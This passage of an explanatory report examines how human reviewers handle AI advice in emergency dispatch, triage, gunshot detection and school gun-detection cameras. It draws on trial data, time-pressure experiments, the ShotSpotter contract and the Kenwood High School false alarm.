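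The totals also limit how many rejections of each kind there could have been. If dispatchers replaced a wrong suggestion with a correct choice *b* times, they must have done the reverse about *b* + 26 times. The two numbers together cannot exceed 126, so *b* is at most 50, and between 26 and 76 rejections turned a correct choice into a wrong one. The model was right in about 477 cases and wrong in 183. Dispatchers therefore replaced between 5% and 16% of its correct suggestions with wrong choices, and corrected at most 27% of its wrong ones. Dispatchers using the model were less accurate than the model alone, but more accurate than staff working without advice.

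Some of these rejections may have been justified. NEWS measures vital signs, and a patient with a broken hip can be in severe pain with nearly normal ones. A nurse who had spoken to the patient would know about the pain. The result was similar on a broader measure that included treatment by the crew, hospital admission and death. On that measure, 69.6% of choices were correct with advice and 63.0% without, but the model had been trained to predict the items in the measure.

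Dispatchers also rejected confident suggestions almost as often as less confident ones. They followed 81.7% of the confident suggestions and 80.3% of the others, although the confident ones were right 78.5% of the time and the others 67.4%. Spangler and colleagues estimated that letting dispatchers overrule the model only when it was less confident would have produced 71.8% correct choices, almost as many as following it every time.

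The overall result is fragile. The odds ratio of 1.28 has a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.63 and a P value of .047. The researchers had to estimate some missing vital signs, and changing the random numbers used for those estimates could change whether the result was statistically significant. They had planned for about 1,500 cases but stopped early so that the study could go into a doctoral thesis. Lee and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias.

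More cases ended up in the group with advice than chance would easily explain. Spangler and colleagues suspect that some dispatchers repeated the request when the software gave them no answer, which would suggest that those dispatchers were not ignoring advice on principle.

The Swedish dispatchers may have relied on the advice more visibly than those in Copenhagen for several reasons. They asked for it, and it arrived when they had to choose. Following it did not send out an extra ambulance, since one was going to someone in any case, although a wrong choice left a sicker patient waiting. The model also had much more room to help in Sweden, where staff alone did only slightly better than chance, whereas staff in Copenhagen already recognised nine in ten of the arrests that the model flagged.

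In Copenhagen, a rule that dispatchers must follow the system would have got help to some patients earlier, but it would have required extra ambulance trips. The Swedish trial suggests that the same rule would have improved dispatchers' choices without extra trips, at least among patients whom a nurse had already judged not to be urgent.

### Comparisons without a real reviewer

These are the only two randomised trials among the 18 studies of AI in ambulance dispatch that Lee and colleagues found from January 2021 to August 2026. Most of the others tested models on past calls, and only some of those models beat the staff. One model's accuracy was 75.0%, against 76.8% for dispatchers. Another's was 60.8%, against 47.6% for call-centre specialists, but it underestimated patients' urgency more often (8.1% against 6.7%).

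Such comparisons measure how much good advice a dispatcher might receive, but not how much of it she would reject. For example, Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, tested a Norwegian stroke-recognition model on recordings and records from Bergen. The model identified nine of 14 strokes that operators had missed, and correctly ruled out stroke in nine of 41 calls where operators had wrongly suspected one.

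An operator who accepted all of that advice would have done much better on those 55 calls. But on ordinary calls, the model's specificity was only 79.6%. Bergen handles about 56,000 medical emergency calls a year, and its region recorded about 1,300 strokes in two years. If the model performed equally well on every call, it would produce more than 11,000 false alerts a year, and fewer than one alert in twenty would be correct. Operators would have to dismiss nearly all the alerts, and would probably dismiss some of the nine correct ones too. Iversen and colleagues had not yet adjusted the alert threshold, so a system in actual use could be more selective, but it would then find fewer strokes.

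Hospital emergency departments face a similar task when they decide whom to treat first. Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, asked triage nurses at six hospitals to predict which patients would need admission and compared their predictions with a model's. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve on the model alone.

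That result came from combining the predictions statistically, so it doesn't show how nurses respond to advice. It does suggest that, for predicting admission, nurses had little useful information that the model lacked. If so, they would have had trouble telling which of the model's predictions to overrule. Nurses may have more to add when judging whether someone in the waiting room is about to collapse, which is harder to predict from records than admission.

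Comparisons with general-purpose chatbots have produced contradictory results. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, which used physicians' ratings as the correct answers, nurses triaged 53.1% of children correctly, ChatGPT 4o 76.1% and Grok 3 47.0%. *AI Falls Short in Emergency Triage* reported that ChatGPT did worse than doctors and nurses on written cases in Vilnius. Newer models have since replaced these, but in the children's study, a nurse who usually trusted her own judgement over the chatbot's would have been right to do so with Grok 3 and wrong with ChatGPT 4o. She might not have been able to tell from the wording of a single suggestion whether the chatbot was more or less accurate than she was.

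Evidence from hospitals that use AI triage advice on real patients is more encouraging, though some of it is publicized by companies with an interest in selling such advice. iatroX describes a study of 174,648 emergency department visits at three sites. After the hospitals introduced AI advice, staff identified 83.1% of patients who needed critical care, up from 78.8%, and the median time from arrival to a first care area fell from 12 minutes to eight. Other changes at the hospitals could have contributed to both improvements.

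*Implementing AI Triage in Your ED*, a guide from the AI company Sully.ai, reports that nurses who agreed with AI triage advice more often did better than nurses who frequently disagreed. They also did better than the AI alone, so they must have rejected some of its advice, and mostly when it was wrong. But nobody assigned nurses to agree more or less often. Those who agreed more often may have been better at triage, and so reached the same answer as a good system before they looked at its advice. Telling the other nurses to agree more often would not give them that skill.

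## What time pressure does to review

In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers recognised the cardiac arrest an average of 20 seconds after seeing an alert. If a centre told them to decide within five seconds, some patients would get help sooner, but the dispatchers might judge the alerts less well.

People in a hurry tend to rely on advice already in front of them, which saves time when the advice is right but lets errors through when it is wrong. If they have already chosen their own answer, however, hurry can make them stick to it and ignore good advice. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in ambulance services, likewise lists rejecting correct solutions and depending too much on mental shortcuts among the possible effects of stress. The experiments below used simulations or tasks outside emergency work, so they are better evidence of how pressure can change a reviewer's behaviour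 than of how much it does so on a live call.

### Puzzles against the clock

The most detailed figures come from *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), in which online participants played a game as doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. One rule might be that an alien with a migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure needs tranquillisers, and another that brain fog implies low blood pressure. The best medicine, the one that used the most symptoms, scored 1. A medicine that fitted the rules but used fewer symptoms scored 0.5, and any other scored 0.

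The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so it would have scored 0.70 on its own. One group of participants got no advice. A second group saw the advice with the puzzle, and a third saw it only after giving a first answer, which they could then change. A fourth group got a random mix of these three arrangements.

Participants under time pressure saw a clock that gave them 60 seconds per alien, plus 20 seconds to reconsider if the advice came after their first answer. The clock turned red at zero, but they could keep working.

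In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with or without the clocks. Overreliance here means the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that participants gave as their own answer.

| | Score, no clock | Score, clock | Seconds per puzzle, no clock | Seconds per puzzle, clock | Overreliance, no clock | Overreliance, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
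| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mix | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

Advice helped more under time pressure, because people working alone did much worse when they hurried. Having the advice from the start added 0.11 points per puzzle without time pressure and 0.23 with it. But the advice also misled people more often when they were hurried. Participants who saw it first caught at most 59% of its flaws without time pressure and at most 41% with it.

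The reviewers' average score fell by only 0.03 while their catch rate fell by nearly a third, because most of the advice was good and some of the flawed advice still earned half marks. A dispatch centre that tracked only average accuracy could miss the same drop in its own reviewers' catch rate.

Under time pressure, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice took 14 seconds longer per puzzle than those who saw the advice first. They copied fewer flawed recommendations, but their average score was not significantly higher.

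Swaroop and colleagues included the mixed group to test whether people rely more on advice when they see it only occasionally. Without time pressure, this group copied more flawed recommendations than people who always saw the advice first. Under time pressure, the difference disappeared. The researchers think time pressure had already raised overreliance so much that seeing advice less often didn't raise it further.

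An earlier experiment with 159 people found a weaker effect. Each participant worked four five-minute blocks, alternating between timed and untimed. When advice was shown first, overreliance rose only from 51% in untimed blocks to 56% in timed ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect seems to have been weaker because participants who had completed a timed block kept working quickly in the untimed blocks that followed. If dispatchers do the same, they may keep checking alerts too quickly after a busy hour ends.

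### The same people keep copying

In both experiments, participants who copied a lot of flawed advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half as well. In the first experiment, however, behaviour in the opening block predicted behaviour in later blocks only if the opening block was timed. A centre that tests its reviewers without time pressure may therefore learn little about which of them will rely on the software in an emergency.

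Swaroop and colleagues divided the participants of the main experiment into two equal groups by how often they copied flawed advice. Even under time pressure, those who copied less did better than both people without advice and the AI alone. Those who copied more did no better than the AI alone when under time pressure. The division partly guarantees this result, because copying bad advice lowers the score. But a similar pattern appeared when the researchers sorted people by their copying in the first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten.

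On hard puzzles under time pressure, frequent copiers in the mixed group scored about 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others did about equally well either way, but were faster when the advice came first. These comparisons were exploratory and based on small subgroups of the mixed group.

Personality questionnaires did not reliably identify the frequent copiers in advance. A later study found that a few well-chosen questions with known answers worked better (its abstract is in a US government archive alongside *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*). A centre could do something similar by slipping staged calls with faulty advice into a training shift, provided the shift was busy enough.

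The puzzles were about fictional aliens, so nobody's health was at stake. Everything needed to solve them was on the screen, whereas a call-taker has to get the evidence by questioning a caller. The puzzles also contained far more flawed advice than an emergency call centre would tolerate, and reviewers might check even less when there are fewer errors to find.

### Experts with ten seconds

Medical specialists also rely on advice more when they hurry. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, first reported the tumour-cell experiment that *Stuck on Suggestions* later analysed further. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown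 for half of the images.

The researchers measured reliance by how far an expert's second estimate moved from the first towards the AI's. An expert who estimated 20%, saw the AI's estimate of 40% and then changed to 30% would score 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a small difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to use the same 560 estimates, reports that the experts' confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 on a five-point scale.

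As in the puzzles, time pressure had less effect when people had advice. Working alone, the experts were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, the figures were 11.7 and 12.2. The AI helped overall, but the experiment was too small to establish that it helped more under pressure.

Rosbach and colleagues found that wrong advice overturned correct judgements about as often with the countdown as without it. But they counted only changes across the 25% threshold that matters for genetic testing, so an expert could move a long way towards a bad estimate without being counted. Among the 19 overturned judgements in each condition, the average distance from the true value was 28 points with the countdown and 19 without. The individual errors varied so much that this difference could be chance.

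*Stuck on Suggestions* found that experts with more years in the field relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. However, a ten-second countdown is unusual for pathologists, whose time pressure usually comes from having a pile of samples to finish by the end of the day. It is closer to what a dispatcher faces, though a dispatcher also has a caller talking at the same time.

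Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people depended more on automation when time was short and another in which they depended on it less.

### When the pressure falls

The findings may disagree partly because researchers limited time at different stages of the decision. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, asked participants to solve spatial problems and estimate quantities. Participants had a limited time to study the problem and answer alone, then another limited time to consider the AI's suggestion and give a final answer.

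Shortening the time before the first answer had different effects in the two tasks. The time after the AI's suggestion had a more consistent effect. People generally kept their first answers, but they were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to think about its advice.

This seems to contradict the puzzle results, in which hurried people relied on advice more. It also fits poorly with *From 911 to Hospital*, which summarises research as showing that people follow advice less blindly when they have enough time after receiving it. The difference may depend on whose answer people started with. Mastrianni and colleagues describe another experiment in which people saw an AI's prediction at the outset and moved further away from wrong predictions when they had more time. In both cases, extra time helped people move away from the answer they started with, whether it was the AI's or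 their own.

One result from the alien puzzles does not fit this explanation. People who answered before seeing the advice copied slightly more of its flaws under time pressure, while Cao and colleagues' result would suggest they would copy fewer. But they had less time for both steps, and a rushed first answer may be easier to give up. The difference was also small enough to be due to chance.

A dispatcher may see the software's advice before or after she forms her own judgment, depending on when the software produces it. An alert that appears ten seconds into a call may become her starting point. If it appears after she has decided that the patient fainted, she has to change her mind to act on it, which is harder the less time she has. A rule to decide quickly could therefore make dispatchers rely too much on early alerts and too little on late ones.

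### Trauma specialists with thirty seconds

The experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues on treating injured children was closer to real emergency decision-making, and the advice in it arrived late. Its 35 participants were specialists from six US health systems. A technical fault removed one person's decisions, leaving 816.

Each specialist handled three cases without AI. In three others, a display showed the vital signs and injuries as a recorded voice reported them. In the remaining six, the same display added the AI's recommendations and an estimate of the child's risk when the voice stopped, with 30 seconds left.

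The table separates final answers participants chose while the voice was still speaking from those they chose afterwards. An odds ratio above 1 means that correct decisions were more likely with AI than without it, after adjusting for differences such as the participant's specialty.

| | Correct, chosen during the report | Correct, chosen afterwards | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
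| No AI | 56% | 55% | – |
| Information only | 55% | 65% | 1.26 (0.79–1.98) |
| Information and recommendation | 64% | 68% | 1.80 (1.21–2.70) |

Only the display with recommendations clearly beat having no AI. It did not clearly beat the display without them, so it is unclear how much the recommendations themselves contributed. This is also in doubt because the two displays showed the same kind of information until the voice stopped, yet answers chosen by then were right 64% of the time in the condition with recommendations and 55% in the one without. Some specialists later corrected a wrong early answer, so it was not counted in the 64%, but too few did so to explain the whole gap. People may have listened more carefully when they expected the AI to give an opinion, or the difference may be chance.

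The recommendations did not measurably slow the specialists, who took about as long to reach their first and final answers in all three conditions and ran out of time on only eight of the 816 decisions. One reason is that they rarely waited for the recommendations. In about half of the decisions, they gave a first answer after hearing the vital signs but before hearing the examination findings. They later changed 11% of their first answers.

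Specialists who had already chosen an answer usually kept it when a recommendation contradicted it. When their answer was wrong and the recommendation was correct, they switched to the right answer in only 15 of 66 decisions. They were even less likely to give up a right answer, keeping it in 29 of the 31 cases where a wrong recommendation contradicted it.

Cao and colleagues' findings would predict this for people with little time to reconsider. But all the specialists worked under time pressure, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have been more open to advice without that pressure. Distrust is another possible reason. Twelve said they had ignored the recommendations, and some objected that they knew nothing about the system's training.

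Showing the recommendation sooner would give it more chance to influence the decision, but it would be based on less information, because the system receives information about the patient no earlier than the team does. Ambulance dispatch software has the same problem. An alert ten seconds into a call may save time, but the caller may not yet have said whether the patient is breathing.

### When the reviewer hasn't noticed

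Sometimes the delay comes before there is anything to review, because nobody has noticed the problem. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting* (Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues) reports a NASA simulation of this situation. Ten certified drone pilots each supervised four drones mapping a wildfire. In some trials, one drone's battery drained too fast, and in others, worsening weather cut visibility for all four.

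In half of the trials, an assistant displayed a risk score from 0 to 100 and sent the pilot messages when the score changed. When the score reached 50, the assistant recommended an action and selected it on the screen for the pilot to approve, change or ignore. In the other trials, pilots had to spot the problem and choose the response themselves.

Dulchinos and colleagues found no significant differences in performance, workload, situational awareness or trust between pilots' results with and without the assistant. Average trust was 4.55 out of 5 with it and 4.33 without it. However, the number of pilots who acted does not fit these findings.

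| | Acted without the assistant | Acted with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Battery failure | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Poor visibility | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Eight pilots missed the battery failure on their own but acted when they had the assistant, and none did the reverse. If the assistant made no difference, a split that one-sided would occur about once in 128 experiments. Pilots who acted also did so sooner with the assistant, after an average of 43 seconds instead of 78 for the battery and 34 instead of 67 for the weather. But the averages without it come from only two pilots for the battery and five for the weather, and leave out everyone who never responded.

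Nine of the ten pilots did what the assistant recommended in both kinds of trial, and the other acted before it made a recommendation. Only half of the pilots previewed an action before carrying it out. With the assistant, this step took an average of about 7.5 seconds in the cases the researchers could time. Dulchinos and colleagues don't mention any wrong recommendations, so the experiment cannot show whether pilots would have caught one, either with a preview of that length or without previewing at all.

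It also put little pressure on the pilots. They rated their workload as low, and no higher in the trials meant to be more complex. The assistant helped mainly by directing their attention to a problem, which a simple battery alarm might have done nearly as well.

### How many seconds a check may take

The break-even condition given earlier treats the reviewer's catch rate and the length of her check as independent. Under time pressure they are connected, because a reviewer who shortens her check may also lower her catch rate.

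In the earlier example, the system is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer rejects 5% of its correct advice. With no delay, her review prevents as much harm as it causes if she catches 45% of errors. If each ten-second wait does 1% as much harm as an error, she has to catch 55%. At that rate, each extra second of checking must raise the catch rate by at least one percentage point to justify the delay, so cutting the check from 15 seconds to five helps only if the catch rate falls by less than ten points.

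In the timed puzzles, people who answered before seeing the advice took 14 seconds longer and caught up to 15 points more of its flaws, which is very close to that rate. If waiting did twice as much harm, as it might in a cardiac arrest, the delay would do more harm than good.

This assumes that time pressure leaves wrongful overrides unchanged, but it may reduce them, because a reviewer who relies more on the system should also reject less of its good advice. Suppose her catch rate falls from 59% to 41%, as it did in the puzzles when people saw the advice first. If she still rejects 5% of correct advice, she corrects 41 errors per 1,000 cases and introduces 45, so the centre would be better off without her check. If her wrongful overrides fall in the same proportion, to about 3.5%, she introduces about 31 errors and still corrects more than she introduces, though this doesn't account for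 the delay. Swaroop and colleagues reported overreliance but not wrongful overrides, so their figures don't show which is more likely.

A centre would do better to measure its own reviewers than to rely on rates measured in a game about aliens. It could record when each alert appeared, when the reviewer acted on it and whether the alert proved correct. If quick decisions were at least as accurate as slow ones on similar calls, a shorter limit would be reasonable. The comparison would have to account for difficulty, because reviewers probably take longer over the alerts that are hardest to judge.

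The 20 seconds in Copenhagen was measured on live calls, but most of it was not spent on review. Dispatchers took about as long when the software hid the alert from them, so considering the alert added no visible delay. But in a filter arrangement, every second spent on the check delays the response.

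## Human checks on automatic alarms

Analysts for ShotSpotter, a system that detects outdoor gunfire, have less than a minute to decide whether to report a sound to police. Camera systems that detect guns in schools or smoke on hillsides have a similar review step. A false alarm can still reach responders if the reviewer misjudges it, or even after the reviewer has correctly identified it as false, as happened at a Maryland high school in October 2025.

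### From a bang to a patrol car

ShotSpotter's microphones sit on light posts and utility poles. When they pick up a bang, an algorithm labels it as gunfire, fireworks or some other noise. A company analyst then listens to the recording, looks at the shape of the sound wave and the number of sensors that registered it, and confirms or changes the label. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, the company designed this check to take less than 60 seconds. If the analyst decides the sound was gunfire, police receive the location, the number of shots and an indication of whether several people were firing. In New York, officers get the alert on their phones.

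For its first 15 years ShotSpotter, now called SoundThinking, had no analysts of its own, and local dispatchers and police judged each sound. It began hiring reviewers in 2011, according to an investigation by the Associated Press. A company witness later testified that the system sometimes gave false positives because "it doesn't have an ear to listen". The company likes to recruit former soldiers and police officers, who know firearms, and musicians, who tend to have a trained ear. It now has more than 170 customers for the system, according to SoundThinking's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

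These analysts can do more than block alerts. They also hear some sounds that the algorithm has labelled as fireworks, so they can identify a shooting that it misclassified, but not one that it dismissed automatically.

Police value ShotSpotter mainly for its speed. In June 2023, New York officers took an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds to respond to a ShotSpotter alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds to respond to a 911 call about shots outdoors. This 98-second gap is far smaller than the five minutes that publicly available data had suggested. The response time for alerts is also measured from when police receive them, so it excludes the analyst's check. If the check takes a full minute, the gap shrinks to 38 seconds. But the 911 figure probably excludes the time before anyone calls, so the real advantage could be larger.

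### What the analysts change

In 2021 the company told the Associated Press that its reviewers agreed with the algorithm more than 90% of the time. It did not answer when reporters later asked whether that was still true. The New York auditors wrote that analysts review and dismiss most of what the sensors detect. Both statements can be correct, because the algorithm may already have labelled most of those sounds as something other than gunfire.

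The 10% figure combines the false alarms the analysts removed with any real shootings they dismissed and any firecrackers they reclassified as gunfire, so it doesn't show whether the analysts help.

The New York audit gives a partial count of missed shootings. In Manhattan in 2022, the system sent police 1,518 alerts but none for 213 shootings that police learned about in other ways. The sensors failed to detect 156 of those. They picked up the other 57, but an analyst or the software dismissed the sound.

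Citywide, police confirmed 20% of alerts as shootings in July 2022 and 17% in September. If Manhattan had similar rates all year, about 260 to 300 of its alerts were confirmed shootings. Human and automatic review together would then have discarded roughly one in six of the confirmed shootings that the sensors detected. The analysts' share of those mistakes is unknown.

July had the most wrongful dismissals (11) and the fewest alerts (95). Analysts who expect fireworks around Independence Day may dismiss gunfire more readily, though with numbers this small the pattern could easily be due to chance.

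### False alarms that reach the police

New York police responded to 940 alerts in June 2023. They confirmed a shooting in 122 cases (13%) and judged 47 alerts (5%) to be unfounded, for example because of firecrackers. In the other 771 cases (82%), they could not tell whether there had been a shooting. The confirmed share ranged from 8% to 20% across the eight months the auditors sampled. Brooklyn Defender Services, whose lawyers represent people accused of crimes, analysed police records from 2015 to 2024 and found that officers had confirmed 16.57% of alerts. Both analyses rely on what police recorded after visiting the scene.

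The company gives a very different figure. A spokesperson told ASIS International, an association for security professionals, that ShotSpotter is 97% accurate across all its police customers and that the firm Edgeworth Analytics has independently verified this. The Associated Press reported that the company commissioned Edgeworth.

An unconfirmed alert may still have come from a real shooting. Tom Chittum, a company executive, told Smart Cities Dive that gunmen may flee or collect their casings and witnesses often leave. He added that police find more evidence when they return in daylight. The New York Police Department also objects to the auditors' measure and says later evidence may confirm more shootings, but it doesn't keep the records needed to count them. The share of false alerts in June 2023 could therefore be anywhere from about 5% to 87%.

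The contract between the company and the police department does nothing to narrow that range. It scores performance as

alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

and sets a target of 90%. A false alarm counts as an alert sent, so it raises the score. In July 2022, Manhattan had 95 alerts, seven missed shootings and 11 wrongly dismissed ones, for a score of 84%. If analysts had passed on 67 more firecrackers that month, the score would have reached 90%. The company owes the city a credit worth two weeks of fees for any borough that falls short in at least two months of a quarter, but it pays nothing for false alarms.

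The contract gives the analysts' employer a financial reason to prefer an alert when analysts are unsure, though there is no direct evidence that analysts relax their standards because of it. The extra alerts take up police time. Officers spent an average of 32 minutes on each unconfirmed alert and 20 minutes on each unfounded one, or about 427 hours in June 2023 if one officer went to each.

The New York City Comptroller repeated that the ShotSpotter contract rewards over-reporting and refused to register an extension, partly on procurement grounds (*Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*). SoundThinking still received about $3.5 million in catch-up revenue from two delayed renewals with the department in early 2025. Chicago did not renew its contract in 2024. Buchanan (2026) reported in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*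 that Phoenix has renewed for $6 million, although there is little data to show that the technology works.

### Quality control or unaccountable discretion

SoundThinking presents its analysts as a useful check on the algorithm. Chittum said that data from millions of reviewed incidents prove that human review adds accuracy and consistency. On this view, most of the 10% of labels that analysts change are machine errors that would have wasted officers' time or left a victim without help.

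Critics see the same changes as decisions that nobody outside the company can check. The Associated Press obtained a confidential 19-page manual that tells analysts to consider whether the sound has the rhythm of gunfire, whether the audio pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree", and whether they are completely certain that it was gunfire. The manual also allows compelling audio to override every other sign. Robert Maher, a gunshot acoustics expert at Montana State University, reviewed the manual and said that listeners can convince themselves that an ambiguous ping is a shot. Max (2023) argues in the law review article *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* that police and prosecutors rely on a method that is untested from start to finish, including the algorithm and the human examiners.

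In 2020, Chicago prosecutors charged Michael Williams with murder for allegedly shooting a man inside his car. Their evidence included data from ShotSpotter, whose algorithm had labelled a noise as a firecracker with 98% confidence. An analyst had quickly changed the label to a gunshot. Williams spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence.

The dismissal shows how much can depend on a change that someone makes in under a minute, though it does not show that the analyst was wrong about the sound. Such a quick judgment may be good enough for sending a patrol car, which can turn back, but a criminal trial requires much stronger proof. A Pulitzer Center summary of an earlier Associated Press investigation similarly describes the tool as good at speeding up police responses, but says that its evidence has failed in some courtrooms.

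Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic scientist who studies voice recognition, thinks the time limit makes mistakes more likely. Other experts told the Associated Press that the limit could push analysts towards calling a doubtful sound gunfire. In a 2022 study that Morrison worked on, the voice-recognition system alone identified voices better than every human listener. He said he did not know whether the same was true of ShotSpotter and that the company should test it.

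Such a test would not be difficult to design. The company could fire guns and set off fireworks at recorded times in several neighbourhoods, then compare the algorithm's labels with the analysts' final ones. The company's claim could be true, but without published results from such a test, outsiders have no good reason to accept it. The critics' strongest objection is therefore to the secrecy. Emergency services routinely rely on people's judgement, but they can usually question those people and examine their record.

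### Cameras that look for guns and smoke

Omnilert's software searches images from a school's existing security cameras for objects that look like guns. Baltimore County Public Schools, in Maryland, introduced it in 2023. When the software raises an alert, safety staff at the school system's central office review the image and either cancel the alert or validate it and notify the police. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), this review happens "immediately", but the document gives no specific time limit.

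Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the gun-detection system had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% had required a call to the police, The Baltimore Banner reported. This figure comes from a state investigation, not from the company, but it measures only how often an alert was serious. It doesn't show how many guns the cameras missed, or how often a reviewer might cancel a real alert after seeing hundreds of false ones caused by objects such as umbrellas and phones.

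ZeroEyes, another company that detects guns on camera, has its own staff check the images before it alerts a client. A reviewer at a distant company may see more alerts than a school employee and so get more practice, but knows less about the building and the people in it.

In California's ALERTCalifornia network of wildfire cameras, software flags possible smoke and fire service staff check the detections. Their task is easier in one respect, because smoke usually stays in view, whereas a gunshot is over before anyone listens to it and a student may put an object away within seconds. A reviewer who suspects fog or dust can watch for another minute or turn to a second camera. How many detections reviewers discard and how many false alarms get through is much less clear for ZeroEyes and the wildfire cameras than for ShotSpotter.

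### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice, eating a bag of Doritos. The school system and county police later published this timeline in a joint statement.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Three officials review the alert and cancel it |
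| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

The three reviewers were the school system's executive director of school safety, one of its safety managers, and a Maryland Safe Schools facilitator with the county police. They reached the right answer in at most two minutes, which was 11 minutes before the principal's call.

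Police came anyway because the principal did not know about the cancellation. Omnilert notifies some administrators at the same time as the reviewers, "for awareness purposes", according to the joint statement. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text that cancels an alert. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

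The software had flagged an object for people to check, but by the time the message reached the officers, it had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) describes what followed, according to a lawsuit the students filed in November 2026. Eight officers, several with guns drawn, ran towards four Black teenagers. They ordered the boys to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. They found no weapon, and one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert."

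Omnilert and the inspector general have not fully agreed on what triggered the alert. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an item that the report did not identify. The inspector general also found no racial bias, partly because the software detects objects and does not use race. That reasoning is incomplete, because software that does not use race can still make more mistakes about some groups, for example if cameras capture dark skin poorly at dusk. Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have reported a group of white students, which no test of the software could answer.

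### When a correction doesn't arrive

The reviewers at Kenwood caught the error, so a study of their judgement would count the case as a success, even though catching it made no difference to the students. The important measure for responders is the share of wrong alerts that reviewers both catch and stop in time, which can be much lower than the share they catch.

When most alerts are false, police can receive more false reports than true ones even if reviewers make no mistakes, because administrators may miss a small share of the cancellations. Suppose a school system gets 1,000 alerts, of which five show real guns, and its reviewers judge every one correctly. They cancel the other 995. If an administrator misses the cancellation and calls the police in 1% of those cases, officers will receive about ten false reports and five true ones.

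The principal's mistake is understandable, because someone who believes there is a gun outside a school and cannot reach the safety office has a strong reason to call a police officer. The alert procedure created the danger by sending the unchecked alert and its correction as separate messages and relying on each recipient to read both. Ten of the fifteen people who received the alert were in the police department, so several people there probably had the cancellation on their phones while officers drove to the school. The inspector general also warned that the school system loses control of an alert once police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

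Most of the changes afterwards concerned training. The school system told administrators to take any concerns directly to senior safety or school officials, and added reminders about Omnilert to its annual safety exercises. It retrained all administrators in November 2025, and the police reminded school officers what to do after hours. The inspector general recommended training twice a year. The inspector general also recommended that the safety office reconsider how many people receive alerts, and that staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages so that everyone sees the same thing. The school system said it would adopt the recommendations.

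Another school in the county had a false alarm less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident. On 7 November 2025, officers searched Parkville High School after an Omnilert alert and found no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database.

The Kenwood students are suing the school system, the police, Omnilert and several individuals, including the principal. They say in their complaint that officials introduced the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). The school system says that it had a protocol and that staff need to follow it. Investigators heard that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but could not verify this because there were no attendance logs.

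## Does human review make responders trust the advice?

No known experiment has compared how much responders trust the same AI advice with and without a human check. The closest evidence suggests that people trust a text more when they think a person wrote it with an AI's help, but hardly more when they think an AI wrote it with a person's help.

More trust would not necessarily be good. Responders who believe that somebody has checked an alert may check less themselves, even if the reviewer catches too few errors to justify their trust. Responders may also assume that a person who passes on an alert has checked it. The police who handcuffed the students at Kenwood High School were acting on a report from the principal, who had overlooked the reviewers' cancellation of the alert.

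### Trust in advice that nobody has reviewed

People can trust AI advice a good deal even when no human has reviewed it. In the first aid simulation by Grace and colleagues, people who failed to control the mannequin's bleeding trusted ChatGPT about as much as those who succeeded. The only participant with a perfect first aid score gave ChatGPT 14 out of 25 for trust, one of the lowest ratings. The nine people with the lowest possible first aid score gave it an average of 19.2, and one of them gave it the maximum of 25.

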